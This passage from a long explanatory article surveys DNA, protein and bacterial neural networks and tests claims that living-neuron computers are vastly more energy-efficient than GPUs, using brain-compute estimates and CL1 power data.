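The reaction begins with a pair of strands, one of which is longer than the other. The extra letters on the longer strand have no partner, and chemists call this bare stretch a toehold. The rest happens in three stages:

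1. A third strand, the invader, binds to the toehold. Its other letters match the same stretch of the long strand that the short strand already occupies.
2. The invader and the short strand compete for this stretch. Fischer and colleagues describe the process as a random walk, in which the border between the two moves back and forth one letter at a time.
3. When the border reaches the far end, the short strand comes off. It can now act as the invader in another reaction.

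The length of the toehold controls the speed of the reaction. Cherry's doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), *Molecular Pattern Recognition and Supervised Learning in DNA-based Neural Networks* (2024), describes circuits with toeholds of five and seven letters. The two extra letters make one kind of reaction roughly a hundred times faster than another, so designers can choose which of two competing reactions happens first.

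### A neuron in a test tube

In 2011, Lulu Qian, Erik Winfree and Jehoshua Bruck built a small neural network from such reactions, using 112 different DNA strands. It had only four artificial neurons and could complete any of four stored patterns from partial information, according to *Communicating Smartly in Molecular Communication Environments* (2025).

A neuron of this kind produces an output only if its total input passes a threshold. In DNA, the threshold is a molecule whose especially long toehold lets it absorb the signal before anything else can react with it. Suppose each of two inputs releases 30 units of signal and the tube contains 40 units of threshold. One input alone has no effect, because the threshold absorbs all 30 units. Both together release 60 units, and the 20 left over trigger the output. In *Accelerating DNA computing via freeze-thaw cycling*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues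 (2023) added a threshold to a circuit that responded to either of two inputs, so that it responded only when both were present.

Negative weights are harder to represent than positive ones because the concentration of DNA cannot fall below zero. The review *Pattern recognition in living cells through the lens of machine learning* describes this as a limit of DNA networks. The 2011 network got around it by representing each value with a pair of signals, which made the network larger.

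Qian and her doctoral student Kevin Cherry avoided negative weights with a different design called winner-take-all. Each possible answer has its own weighted sum, and only the answer with the largest sum produces an output. For example, a network with two inputs might decide between answers A and B. The weights are concentrations in nanomoles per litre (nM), and 1 nM is about 600 million strands in a microlitre.

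| | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 30 nM | 5 nM |
| Input 2 | 10 nM | 25 nM |

If both input strands are present, five kinds of reaction follow:

1. **Multiplication:** Each input releases strands from its weight molecules. Input 1 releases 30 nM for A and 5 nM for B, and input 2 releases 10 nM and 25 nM. A "fuel" strand frees the input after each reaction, so a small amount of input can use up all the weight molecules.
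2. **Addition:** Further reactions convert everything released for A into one kind of strand and everything released for B into another. There are now 40 nM of strand A and 30 nM of strand B.
3. **Competition:** An "annihilator" molecule binds one strand of each kind and turns both into waste. This removes 30 nM of each and leaves 10 nM of strand A.
4. **Restoration:** The remaining A strands release output strands from a fixed supply, again with the help of fuel. The output reaches its full level however narrowly A won.
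5. **Readout:** The output strand separates a fluorescent dye from a molecule that suppresses its glow, and an instrument measures the light.

If only input 2 is present, the sums are 10 nM and 25 nM, so B wins.

In this scheme, an input strand is either present or absent, so the network can multiply a weight only by 1 or 0. It could not process the inputs 2 and 3 from the earlier GPU example. Cherry suggests that an extra amplifier circuit could allow graded inputs.

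The competition is also imperfect because some losing strands trigger an output before they meet an annihilator, and more do so when the losing sum is high. Cherry found that the circuit gives the right answer if the two sums are not too similar and not both very high.

### Recognising digits in 2018

Cherry and Qian used this design in 2018 to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, the image collection also used in the reservoir experiment with neurons. They shrank each image to 10 × 10 pixels and made 20 of the pixels black. Each of the 100 pixels had its own DNA strand, and an image was a mixture of the strands for its 20 black pixels.

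Cherry and Qian trained the network on an ordinary computer. To tell sixes from sevens, they averaged a hundred examples of each digit, kept the 20 most common pixels and turned their averages into concentrations. The network needed 104 kinds of molecule for any one image and 184 to cover all possible images.

By calculation, 98% of the sixes and sevens in the collection fell on the correct side of the dividing line, and 90% were far enough from it for the chemistry to work reliably. Cherry and Qian tested 36 images from this 90%, and the network classified all of them correctly, including some that differed from the stored digit in 30 of the 100 pixels. The test shows that the chemistry follows the calculation, but it does not show how accurate the network would be on ordinary handwriting, because the researchers had excluded the difficult images.

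With 40 weights, the calculation takes only about 80 operations, counted the same way as for a GPU. The network also does not use the layout of the image. Cherry points out that the 100 pixels could just as well be in a single row, and that the network is poor at recognising digits that have moved or turned.

Nine digits were harder because every pair of answers needs its own annihilator, which would mean 36. Cherry and Qian instead arranged the digits in three rows and three columns and used two smaller competitions to determine the row and the column. This needed only six annihilators but was much less accurate. Even in theory, the network could recognise only 47% of the images, about half as many as a linear readout on a computer. Fewer than half of those were far enough from a dividing line to test. The 99 images that Cherry and Qian tried produced the right outputs, which they read at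 least 24 hours after adding the input.

A larger network would need far more kinds of molecule. Cherry gives the number for n inputs and m possible answers, if every input connects to every answer:

```
n × m  +  2n  +  4m  +  m × (m − 1) / 2
```

The first term counts the weights, each of which is a separate kind of molecule with its own sequence, and the last term counts the annihilators. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which is small for a language model, would need about 1.5 million kinds of molecule. They would all share one liquid, and each would have to react almost only with its intended partners. Winner-take-all is also the wrong rule for most layers of a language model, because those layers pass on many values at once.

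The large number of molecules in a tube does not make up for this. In Adleman's experiment, different strands represented different routes, so the tube tested many candidates at once. In a DNA neural network, all copies of a strand together represent one number, and billions of molecules produce one answer.

DNA networks have one practical advantage over DNA logic circuits, which compute with fixed true-or-false rules. Cherry and Qian could give their network a new task by mixing the same molecules in different amounts, whereas a logic circuit would need different molecules.

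### Learning inside the tube

The 2018 network could not learn because a computer had set its weights in advance. In *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks*, Cherry and Qian (2025) instead trained molecules in the test tube, using the same set of molecules to classify different sets of 100-pixel images.

The new network contains weight molecules for every possible connection between pixels and digits, but these molecules are initially blocked. Caltech's *DNA-based neural network learns from examples to solve problems* describes the connections as molecular wires that examples can switch on. During training, the researchers add the strands for an image and a label that identifies the digit. *DNA Circuits That Learn* (Huang and Noh, 2025) explains that the pixels and the label together release activator strands for that digit. The activators then turn blocked weights into working ones.

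The amount of activator determines the weight. Suppose each example releases 1 nM of activator for every black pixel, and the network receives three images of a six. A pixel that is black in all three images ends up with a weight of 3 nM for "six", and a pixel that is black in only one ends up with 1 nM. The reactions in the tube have in effect added up the examples, much as the computer did for the 2018 network. New images then go through the same winner-take-all competition as before.

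This is learning from examples, but it is much simpler than gradient descent. The network never compares its output with the correct answer, so it cannot adjust its weights to correct errors. Adding up examples works for simple patterns when the examples of each resemble their average, but it cannot replace backpropagation in a network with several layers.

According to Caltech, the network uses more than a thousand types of strand, all in a tiny droplet. *A profile in courage*, a LessWrong post about the paper, estimates about 1,200 types and an accuracy of 53% to 81%, depending on the digit. Cherry's thesis describes networks that learned two digits at a time, such as 0 and 1. If the accuracy figures come from tests of this kind, the lowest is barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

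The project took seven years. After three, Cherry and Qian gave up their first design and started again, because each solution to a problem with the molecules created another problem elsewhere. Larger networks could be harder still to build, because each new DNA strand can interfere with any strand already in the tube. On a chip, the existing weights keep working when a designer adds memory for another one.

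The network also could not reset itself. Its reactions form more stable combinations of strands and use up fuel and weight molecules. The waste has no free toeholds, so it cannot react again. According to the LessWrong post, the system works only once, though its memory lasts for days in the tube and for months in a freezer.

Huang and Noh call the network both "retrainable" and "use-once". Both can be true if retraining means starting with a fresh batch of the same molecules. But a network that is used up after one answer cannot do a GPU's work, which requires using the same weights many times.

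### Recharging with heat

*Heat-rechargeable computation in DNA logic circuits and neural networks* (Song and Qian, 2025), published a month after the learning paper, describes a way to reuse DNA circuits. Song and Qian designed strands that fold back on themselves, which makes it hard for each strand to bind to the partner it would form a more stable pair with. Chemists call this state a kinetic trap, and Caltech (2025) compares it to a compressed spring. During a computation, a catalyst strand opens the fold, the two partners bind and the reaction releases the stored energy.

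Heating the tube separates the strands again. As the tube cools, each strand folds up before it can bind to its partner, because the two halves of the fold are already next to each other. This returns the circuit to its starting state. Hahn and Shih (2019), in *Thermal cycling of DNA devices via associative strand displacement*, had already used temperature jumps to refuel a small DNA circuit. Song and Qian extended the idea to logic circuits and neural networks with more than 200 kinds of molecule. The circuits recharged within minutes and completed at least 16 rounds of computation with different inputs.

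This removes the strongest form of the objection that DNA circuits work only once. Each round still leaves the remains of old input strands in the tube, but almost no other waste.

Song and Qian do not combine the heat reset with learning. They suggest repeated computation and learning without labels for later work. To improve over many rounds, a network would need weights that survive the heat while the rest of the network resets. The 2025 learning network stores its weights in the same kind of weak bonds between strands that heat breaks, so the two designs may be hard to combine.

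### Faster reactions in ice

DNA circuits are slow because their strands have to drift through the liquid until they happen to meet. A higher concentration of DNA would make them meet sooner but also cause more unwanted reactions, so researchers keep it low. Some groups have instead fixed the molecules close together on a surface made of DNA. Zhu and colleagues report that one such circuit computed a simple function of two inputs within an hour, but that assembly errors limit the size of these systems.

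Their own method is to freeze and thaw the tube repeatedly. As the water turns to ice, it pushes the DNA and salt into narrow channels of liquid between the crystals, where the strands are much more concentrated. Thawing mixes them again. Each cycle consists of one minute in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C and five minutes in water at 37 °C.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network, a type of neural network that applies the same small filter to different parts of an image. An earlier DNA version from the same laboratory could sort 144-pixel inputs into 32 categories, according to *Lipid vesicle-based molecular robots*. The version used in the freezing experiment had about 200 kinds of molecule and recognised eight digits. It took about 36 hours to produce an answer at 25 °C, but less than 20 minutes with three cycles of freezing and thawing, about 120 times faster.

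The network needed three cycles with magnesium sulphate but seven with magnesium nitrate, because the sulphate led to narrower channels in the ice.

The speed-up is large, but the accuracy test was easy. The researchers used only eight images, one for each digit, and these were the same patterns the network was designed to recognise. The 90% accuracy they report for the model comes from software. Freezing also somewhat increased unwanted reactions in their smaller logic circuits, though the outputs remained clear. Most of the 20 minutes goes into cooling and warming the tube, so faster chemistry alone would not shorten the process much further.

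### Enzymes that renew the signal

Enzymes can also keep a DNA circuit running. In a common set of three, one enzyme builds new signal strands on a DNA template, another cuts them loose, and the third destroys old signals. The circuit can thus keep replacing its signals until it runs out of building blocks or the enzymes wear out.

Okumura and colleagues built a neural network with such enzymes in 2022, which Takiguchi, Takeuchi and colleagues describe in *Harnessing DNA computing and nanopore decoding for practical applications* (2025). Its two inputs are DNA concentrations, so each pair of inputs is a point on a plane. Each of the two units in the first layer has a dividing line across the plane and responds if the point lies on a certain side of it. A final unit responds only if neither of these does. Together, the three units divide the plane into three regions.

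This network accepts graded inputs and has a negative weight on one of its four input connections, neither of which was possible with the 2018 classifier. But it has only two inputs, compared with the classifier's 100.

Enzymes can also be fast. Zhu and colleagues cite a logic circuit that uses an enzyme to calculate square roots in about 25 minutes without freezing. But they warn that enzymes may become unstable when conditions change, and that interference between strands limits larger circuits.

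### Proteins in human cells

The networks described so far all work in test tubes. *A synthetic protein-level neural network in mammalian cells* (Chen, Linton and colleagues, 2024) describes a winner-take-all network built from proteins and put into living human kidney cells. The network takes two proteins as inputs and identifies which is more abundant.

Each of the two possible answers is a protease, an enzyme that cuts other proteins. The researchers split each protease into two halves that do nothing on their own. An input protein binds to one half and exposes a site where the second half can attach, which produces a working enzyme. If an input can bind to halves of both proteases, it divides between them in proportion to how much of each is present, so these amounts act as the weights.

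The two proteases then compete. Their unused halves carry a tag that makes cells destroy them quickly. A working protease cuts this tag off halves of its own kind, so more of them survive. It also disables the other protease by cutting off its connecting piece. As a result, a protease with only a small lead can clearly win.

In simulations, the two outputs differed clearly within three hours, but the winning output took about 100 hours to reach its full level. The decision was less sharp in real cells. When the two inputs were similar, the output changed gradually instead of switching completely from one answer to the other.

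Even in this small network, the eight starting proteins combine and cut one another to form 158 different proteins and complexes, which take part in 310 reactions. Chen and colleagues added a third possible answer by introducing a third protease, and each further answer would need another protease that does not interfere with the existing ones.

Such a network is attractive because it can act directly on the cell around it. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues connected an output to a protein that triggers cell death, so the inputs determined whether cells lived or died. A GPU cannot control cells this way, but doing so is a different task from running a machine-learning model.

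### Bacteria that add up signals

In *Synthetic neural-like computing in microbial consortia for pattern recognition*, Li, Rizik and colleagues (2021) divided the work of a neuron between groups of *E. coli* bacteria. "Sender" bacteria produce a signal molecule in response to an input chemical. The signals from all senders mix in the liquid, which adds them up, and "receiver" bacteria glow if the total is high enough.

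The weight of an input is the amount of signal its senders produce. Li and colleagues changed it by altering four DNA letters in the promoter, which controls how strongly a gene works. They also made a sender with a negative weight, which produces less signal when the input is present.

Their first network had four inputs, with weights of 450, 3,500, 900 and 3,500. If the first, third and fourth inputs are on, the total is 4,850, which is above the upper threshold of 4,500. If only the first and third are on, the total is 1,350, which is below the lower threshold of 4,000. For patterns on a 3 × 3 grid, which have nine inputs, the researchers found the weights by gradient descent on a computer and then chose bacteria to match those weights.

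The four-input network took five and a half hours to produce one answer. The senders grew with their input chemicals for 210 minutes, then for another 30 after dilution, and were then mixed with the receivers for 90 more. A person also had to dilute and combine the cultures between these steps.

| Network | Inputs | Possible answers | Time for one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, nine digits (2018) | 100 | 9 | at least 24 hours |
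| DNA, convolutional (2023) | 144 | 8 | about 36 hours, or under 20 minutes with freezing |
| DNA, trained in the tube (2025) | 100 | 2 | minutes to hours |
| Proteins in human cells (2024) | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 hours for a clear difference, about 100 for full output (simulated) |
| Bacteria (2021) | 4 | 2 | 5.5 hours |

Some of the same researchers later put the whole neuron into a single type of bacterium. In *Synthetic neuromorphic computing in living cells*, Rizik, Danial and colleagues (2022) call their unit a "perceptgene". It works with the logarithms of its inputs, which suits gene circuits because their signals can vary over a wide range. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original numbers, so the perceptgene in effect raises each input to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With weights of 2 and 1, inputs of 3 and 5 would give 3² × 5 = 45, whereas an ordinary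 neuron would give 2×3 + 1×5 = 11. An engineer would therefore have to train a model for this arithmetic rather than copy the weights of an existing one.

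## Energy and the argument from the twenty-watt brain

The case for biological computing rests largely on one comparison. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas a single B300 GPU draws up to 1,400 watts and a large data centre draws many megawatts. Proponents conclude that computers made of brain cells could save most of the electricity that AI uses. This follows only if four statements are all true:

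1. The brain does at least as much useful work as a GPU.
2. Its efficiency comes from living tissue rather than from the way the brain is organised.
3. Neurons in a dish are as efficient as neurons in a brain.
4. The equipment that keeps the neurons alive and connected does not use up the saving.

### How many operations a brain performs

Researchers estimate how fast a computer would have to run to do everything a brain does. They cannot simply count the brain's operations, because neurons do not multiply numbers. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of making the estimate.

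The method he trusts most counts the signals between neurons. In a shorter version, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith puts the brain at roughly 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. He thinks that a neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds on average. Each spike passes through all of the neuron's synapses, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to work out the effect at each one:

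```
10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second
      = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals × 1 to 100 operations
      = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second
```

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He sees less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. These figures estimate a sufficient speed, and a better program might need less, because the brain may not do tasks in the most efficient way.

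Another method starts from the retina, a piece of neural tissue that engineers can partly imitate. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated that it performs 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming that it only detects edges and movement. Neural networks that predict the firing of real retinal cells need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. Scaling these numbers up to a whole brain gives a range of 10¹² to 10²⁰, and Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight.

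Supporters of biological computing tend to use higher figures. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate of about one exaFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second, from a 2023 paper that set out "organoid intelligence". Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, calculate 6.24 × 10¹⁸ from a theoretical model in which groups of neurons form spheres to save energy.

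The table shows 20 watts divided by each estimate, alongside the figure for a server of eight B300s, which uses about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation at peak speed.

| Brain's operations per second | Energy per operation | Compared with a B300 server |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith, low end) | 2 × 10⁻¹² J | 15 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith, central figure) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 6.5 times less |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith, high end) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 650 times less |
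| 10¹⁸ (the exaFLOPS estimate) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | 6,500 times less |
| 6.24 × 10¹⁸ (Ma and Guo) | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | about 40,000 times less |
| 10²¹ (under 10% likely to be exceeded, Carlsmith) | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 6.5 million times less |

The brain could therefore be less efficient than a GPU or millions of times more efficient, depending on which estimate is right. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a B300 does 15 times as many operations per second as a brain and draws 70 times the power. Real programs seldom reach the GPU's peak speed, so the brain's efficiency advantage could be a few times larger than the table shows, though still modest compared with what companies claim.

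Counting operations leaves out memory, as Carlsmith warns, and the brain is much further ahead in memory. At 4 bits per weight, a B300 can hold about 580 billion weights. The brain has 170 to 1,700 times as many synapses, and enough GPUs to hold one weight per synapse would draw between 240 kilowatts and 2.4 megawatts. A proponent could reasonably base the argument on this comparison instead, but it assumes that a computer needs one weight per synapse to do the same work. Language models already write and translate well with far fewer weights than the brain has synapses.

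### A million times, or ten billion

The claim that living neurons use a million times less energy than silicon has spread widely. Tom's Hardware's *World's first bioprocessor uses 16 human brain organoids* reports that FinalSpark makes this claim about bioprocessors like its own. Cuthbertson's *Are living brain computers the solution to AI's biggest problem?* quotes a researcher who makes it about living neurons in general.

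FinalSpark divides the 21 megawatts of the Frontier supercomputer by the 20 watts of a brain, which gives about one million. Frontier performs a little over one exaFLOPS, so the calculation assumes that a brain does too. Frontier is also a poor stand-in for AI hardware. It dates from 2022, and its exaFLOPS figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than neural networks need. Each operation on Frontier takes about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, around 150 times as much as on a B300 server.

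Compared with B300 servers instead of Frontier, a brain assumed to perform one exaFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations per second) is only 6,500 times as efficient. To be a million times as efficient, it would have to perform 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, 1,500 times the top of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible.

The claim is true, and even modest, if it is only about power. A FinalSpark organoid has about 10,000 neurons. If they use as much energy as neurons in a brain, the organoid runs on about two millionths of a watt, 700 million times less than a B300. But this is because the organoid is tiny, and nobody has shown that it does a comparable amount of work. ScienceAlert pointed out that there are no figures for the energy use or processing power of FinalSpark's own system. Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024), in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*,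 present the system as a tool for finding out how to compute with neurons. Fred Jordan gave Scientific American a smaller figure, 100,000 times less energy, and described it as a goal.

The largest claim, which National Geographic attributes to research at Johns Hopkins, is a saving of up to ten billion times. Here physics sets a limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit (resetting a memory cell to zero whatever it held before) always releases a certain amount of heat. The minimum depends only on the temperature T and Boltzmann's constant k:

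```
k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules
```

The Landauer limit applies to ordinary arithmetic because ordinary arithmetic erases information. A sum of 7, for example, could come from 3 and 4 or from 2 and 5. A B300 server uses about 40 million times the limit for each operation, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But an operation that used ten billion times less energy than the server's would be more than 200 times below the limit, and one that used ten billion times less than Frontier's would still be slightly below it. The claim of a ten-billion-fold saving could therefore hold only for a measure other than energy per operation, such as the total energy needed to learn a task.

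Ma and Guo also use Landauer's principle to calculate that the brain reaches 79% of the efficiency that physics allows, and they take this as support for their estimate of the brain's speed. At 20 watts and 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, that efficiency would require each operation to erase about 850 bits, but the two inputs of a 64-bit multiplication contain only 128. The 79% figure therefore depends on what they count as an operation, and it is weak support for the model.

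### People and models on the same tasks

Language models now do some of the same tasks as people, so researchers can compare the energy each uses per finished task without first deciding what counts as an operation.

The simplest task is producing words. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules for each word. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on neuromorphic engineering, compares this figure with public measurements of language models and finds that models on ordinary GPUs are about as efficient as people or more so. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) cites a measurement for DeepSeek V3, a large model, which used a median of 9.3 watt-hours per answer, with answers averaging almost 9,000 tokens. That is 3.7 joules per token, or about 7.5 joules per word at two tokens per word.

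A proponent could object that a speaking brain also sees, hears, keeps its balance and regulates the body. *More than MACs* counts the entire 20 watts because a brain cannot switch these functions off while it talks. That is the right way to count for someone who only wants the words. By the same logic, the comparison should include the rest of the body, which needs roughly another 80 watts at rest and raises the energy use to about 30 joules per word.

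The results are similar for harder tasks. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports GPU energy for questions from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Among models that scored above 80%, each correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours, depending on the model and the hardware. Contestants have three hours for 15 questions, and in that time a 20-watt brain uses 60 watt-hours. A contestant with a perfect score therefore uses 4 watt-hours per correct answer, and one who gets five questions right uses 12, both within the range for the models.

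For short everyday questions, the result depends heavily on how the operator runs the model. *Energy Use of AI Inference* finds that earlier estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they ignored standard techniques such as processing many requests together. One such estimate for Llama 3.1 70B, a medium-sized model, was about 1 watt-hour per question, which is as much energy as a brain uses in three minutes.

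The energy comparison favours the brain much more for training. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, roughly 14,000 times less. A child also learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples, while a model needs vast amounts of data.

Two things reduce this advantage. First, Zador and colleagues note that a newborn's brain already has useful wiring, which evolution produced over an enormous number of generations, whereas engineers usually start a network with random weights. Second, a company can train a model once and then offer it to everyone. Divided among 100 million users, 50 gigawatt-hours of training energy is half a kilowatt-hour each, about what one brain uses in a day.

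These comparisons cover only tasks that AI does well. Zador and colleagues write that no existing system can crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. For such tasks, no machine's energy use can be compared with a person's. The brain's 20 watts are most impressive in controlling a body, and much less so in producing text or solving equations.

### Tissue or organisation

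Even where the brain is more efficient, living tissue may not be the reason. Zador and colleagues blame the architecture of current computers, which use far more energy to move data between memory and processor than to do arithmetic. A brain avoids this energy use, and only a small fraction of its neurons are active at any moment, while a typical language model uses a large number of weights for every token.

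Carlsmith's numbers support this explanation. If a 20-watt brain sends 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals through its synapses each second, each signal takes between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 2 × 10⁻¹² joules. With that energy, a B300 server could do between a seventh of an operation and 15 operations. So a signal in the brain does not use dramatically less energy than an operation on a chip. The brain saves energy mainly by sending few signals, with most of its synapses silent at any given time.

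If organisation is what matters, engineers can try to copy it without using cells. Zador and colleagues draw this conclusion, and their long-term goal is a silicon supercomputer that matches today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt.

Fischer and colleagues put the energy per operation at 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² joules for living cells and about 10⁻¹² for silicon processors, though the B300 is nearer 10⁻¹³. Their range for memristive devices, electronic components that store a weight as electrical conductance, is the same as for living cells. Some superconducting and magnetic devices need even less, although the superconducting ones must be kept extremely cold. These figures are rough, and an "operation" means something different in each material, but they are no evidence that only living matter can be this efficient.

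Proponents can answer that the brain's organisation is hard to copy. A neuron grows and changes its own thousands of connections in three dimensions, while chips are mostly flat. Fischer and colleagues note that heat and wiring limit how far engineers can stack circuits. If only tissue can provide such dense wiring at low cost, then tissue matters after all. This answer holds only if neurons in a dish have the organisation that makes a brain efficient.

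### From a brain to a dish

A culture probably has little of that organisation. The brain cells in today's systems are immature and resemble fetal cells in structure and behaviour, and National Geographic reports that they lack the architecture of a mature brain. In the grid-navigation experiment, the neurons formed a flat layer over the electrodes, with unplanned connections between them.

The cells themselves may well use as little energy as they would in a brain. Twenty watts shared among 10¹¹ neurons is 0.2 billionths of a watt each, so 200,000 neurons would need about 40 millionths of a watt. It is uncertain how much useful work they do with that energy. A whole brain can hold a conversation on 20 watts, but a 500,000th of a brain may not be able to do a 500,000th of that work, because many functions may appear only when large, specialised regions work together.

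Proponents could argue that researchers have only begun to learn how to stimulate cultures, and that better methods will bring out abilities the cultures already have. The grid experiment partly supports this, since the cells improved only under some stimulation settings. But the argument is a prediction about future cultures, so it cannot justify an efficiency figure for present ones.

### What a CL1 uses

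The best data on support equipment come from Zhou and colleagues, who took 96,186 power readings from 67 CL1 units over two days. The median was 22.7 watts, and the middle 98% of readings fell between 10.6 and 25.5 watts. The company's public figure of about 25 watts is therefore accurate for a single unit.

A rack may use more power than its units combined. According to The Next Web, Cortical Labs puts a full rack at 800 to 1,000 watts, but 20 units at 25 watts each would use only 500. Either a full rack holds more units than the 20-unit rack in Singapore, or shared equipment adds 15 to 25 watts per unit. The Next Web first reported the rack figure as the power of a single unit, then corrected it.

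Almost none of the 22.7 watts goes into the neurons. The table shows how much power a CL1 uses per neuron. Laboratories usually place 200,000 neurons on the chip, but some reports imply 800,000. In the final stage of the grid experiment, Zhou and colleagues left out the hippocampal half, which left about 100,000 neurons.

| | Power per neuron | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 0.0002 microwatts | |
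| CL1 with 800,000 neurons | 28 microwatts | 140,000 times as much |
| CL1 with 200,000 neurons | 114 microwatts | 570,000 times as much |
| CL1 with 100,000 neurons | 227 microwatts | 1.1 million times as much |

The support equipment thus almost exactly cancels the million-fold saving that proponents hope for. A human body also has to keep its brain warm and fed, but at rest the body uses only about four times as much energy as the brain.

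If the 200,000 neurons in a CL1 worked as well as neurons in a brain, and a brain performed one exaFLOPS, the culture would perform 2 × 10¹² operations per second. At 22.7 watts, each operation would take about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, nearly 90 times as much as on a B300 server. With Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, it would take nearly 90,000 times as much. The CL1 would use less energy per operation than the server only if a brain performed about 10²⁰ operations per second or more.

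Cortical Labs could fairly reply that the CL1 is an early research product and that its overhead per neuron will shrink as the number of neurons grows, because heating a dish takes about the same energy whether it holds a hundred thousand cells or a million. To match a B300 server's computation per watt while drawing 22.7 watts, a unit would need about 17 million neurons if a brain performs one exaFLOPS, or 17 billion, about a sixth of a human brain, if Carlsmith's central figure is right.

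More neurons would also need more nutrients, and a larger network would need more electrodes to get data in and out. Fischer and colleagues warn that in many experimental systems, sensing and signal conversion use more energy than the computation itself. The overhead per neuron should fall as cultures grow, but the total is unlikely to stay at 22.7 watts.

### The energy of one move

The grid experiment allows a test of the argument on a finished task, because Zhou and colleagues report both the CL1's power consumption and the game's timing. The signal lasted two to four seconds and the feedback twice as long, so a full move took 6 to 12 seconds. At 22.7 watts, the CL1 used 136 to 272 joules per move.

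The DQN that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison had only eight hidden units. If it takes the smell signal as its single input and has one output for each of the three moves, it has 32 weights and needs about 64 operations to choose a move. Learning from the result takes several times as many, but 1,000 operations should be enough for both.

The energy for these operations depends on the machine. Zhou and colleagues cite 579 to 641 watts as typical for a workstation with a GPU. Suppose that such a machine takes a millisecond per move, mostly to run the game and the surrounding software. A microcontroller, a small chip used in household appliances, would be more sensible. One that draws a tenth of a watt and performs ten million operations per second would take a tenth of a millisecond per move.

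| | Energy for one move |
|---|---|
| CL1, whole unit | 136 to 272 J |
| DQN on a 641-watt workstation | 0.64 J |
| Neurons alone, at the brain's rate | 0.00012 to 0.00024 J |
| DQN on a microcontroller | 0.00001 J |
| DQN, operations alone at a B300 server's peak efficiency | 0.00000000013 J |

If the workstation takes one millisecond per move, the CL1 uses 200 to 400 times as much energy per move. The workstation would have to take 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per move to use as much energy as the CL1.

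The neurons alone would use much less than the workstation but 12 to 24 times as much as the microcontroller. If cultured neurons need as much energy as neurons in a brain, the culture would be less efficient than suitable silicon at this task even if the heaters, pumps and electronics used no energy. The last row shows how little arithmetic the task requires, but it has little practical meaning because a program this small could never keep a large GPU busy.

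The cultures needed less practice than the DQN but more energy. A CL1 used between 31,000 and 52,000 joules for five rounds of 30 moves, with two minutes of rest between rounds. The DQN needed at least 20 rounds to reach the same score, but the workstation would use less than 400 joules to run them. Even 1,000 rounds, enough for the DQN to reach its maximum score, would use only about 19,000 joules.

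The comparison would favour the neurons more in a robot, whose computer has to stay on while it waits, so low power use is an advantage. A workstation that is on for 6 to 12 seconds per move uses roughly 3,800 to 7,700 joules, far more than a CL1. But a robot with such a simple task could use the microcontroller, which would need about one joule in the same time.

Proponents can also argue that the task is too easy to show what neurons can do. A harder game would need a larger DQN and more energy, while the same culture might learn it on the same 22.7 watts. This is possible in principle, because the grid task may use only a small part of the culture's capacity. No experiment has yet shown a culture learning a task hard enough for this difference in energy use to matter.

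### Why there is no proper benchmark

Zhou and colleagues give power figures for a workstation and the CL1, and the CL1 draws 25 to 28 times less. They offer the data as a starting point for later studies and do not claim that the CL1 is 25 times as efficient. Efficiency also depends on how much computation each machine does with that power.

Engineers usually measure the energy efficiency of accelerators in FLOPS per watt, but Zhou and colleagues reject that measure for neurons. Neurons compute through continuous, noisy chemical and electrical processes, so there are no separate arithmetic operations to count. Neuroscientists also don't agree on how neurons process information, so nobody can say how many operations a given culture performs. Both reasons are sound, but they also count against the million-fold claim, which depends on a FLOPS figure for the brain.

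Measuring energy per finished task avoids the problem. Fischer and colleagues propose that researchers report the energy used for each classified image or each step in a control task, and state whether the figure covers the material alone, the material with its input and readout, or the full system including incubation and life support. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for living neurons and a computer on the same task. The calculation for the grid game is a rough substitute, and Cortical Labs could easily improve on it by measuring the energy both machines use while they play.

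### DNA and the energy of a reset

DNA reactions come much closer to the physical limit than neurons or chips do. Adleman calculated the energy for joining two strands of DNA, which he counted as one operation. The cell's fuel molecule, ATP, supplies it by breaking apart:

```
8 kilocalories per mole ≈ 33,500 joules for 6 × 10²³ operations
                        ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation
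```

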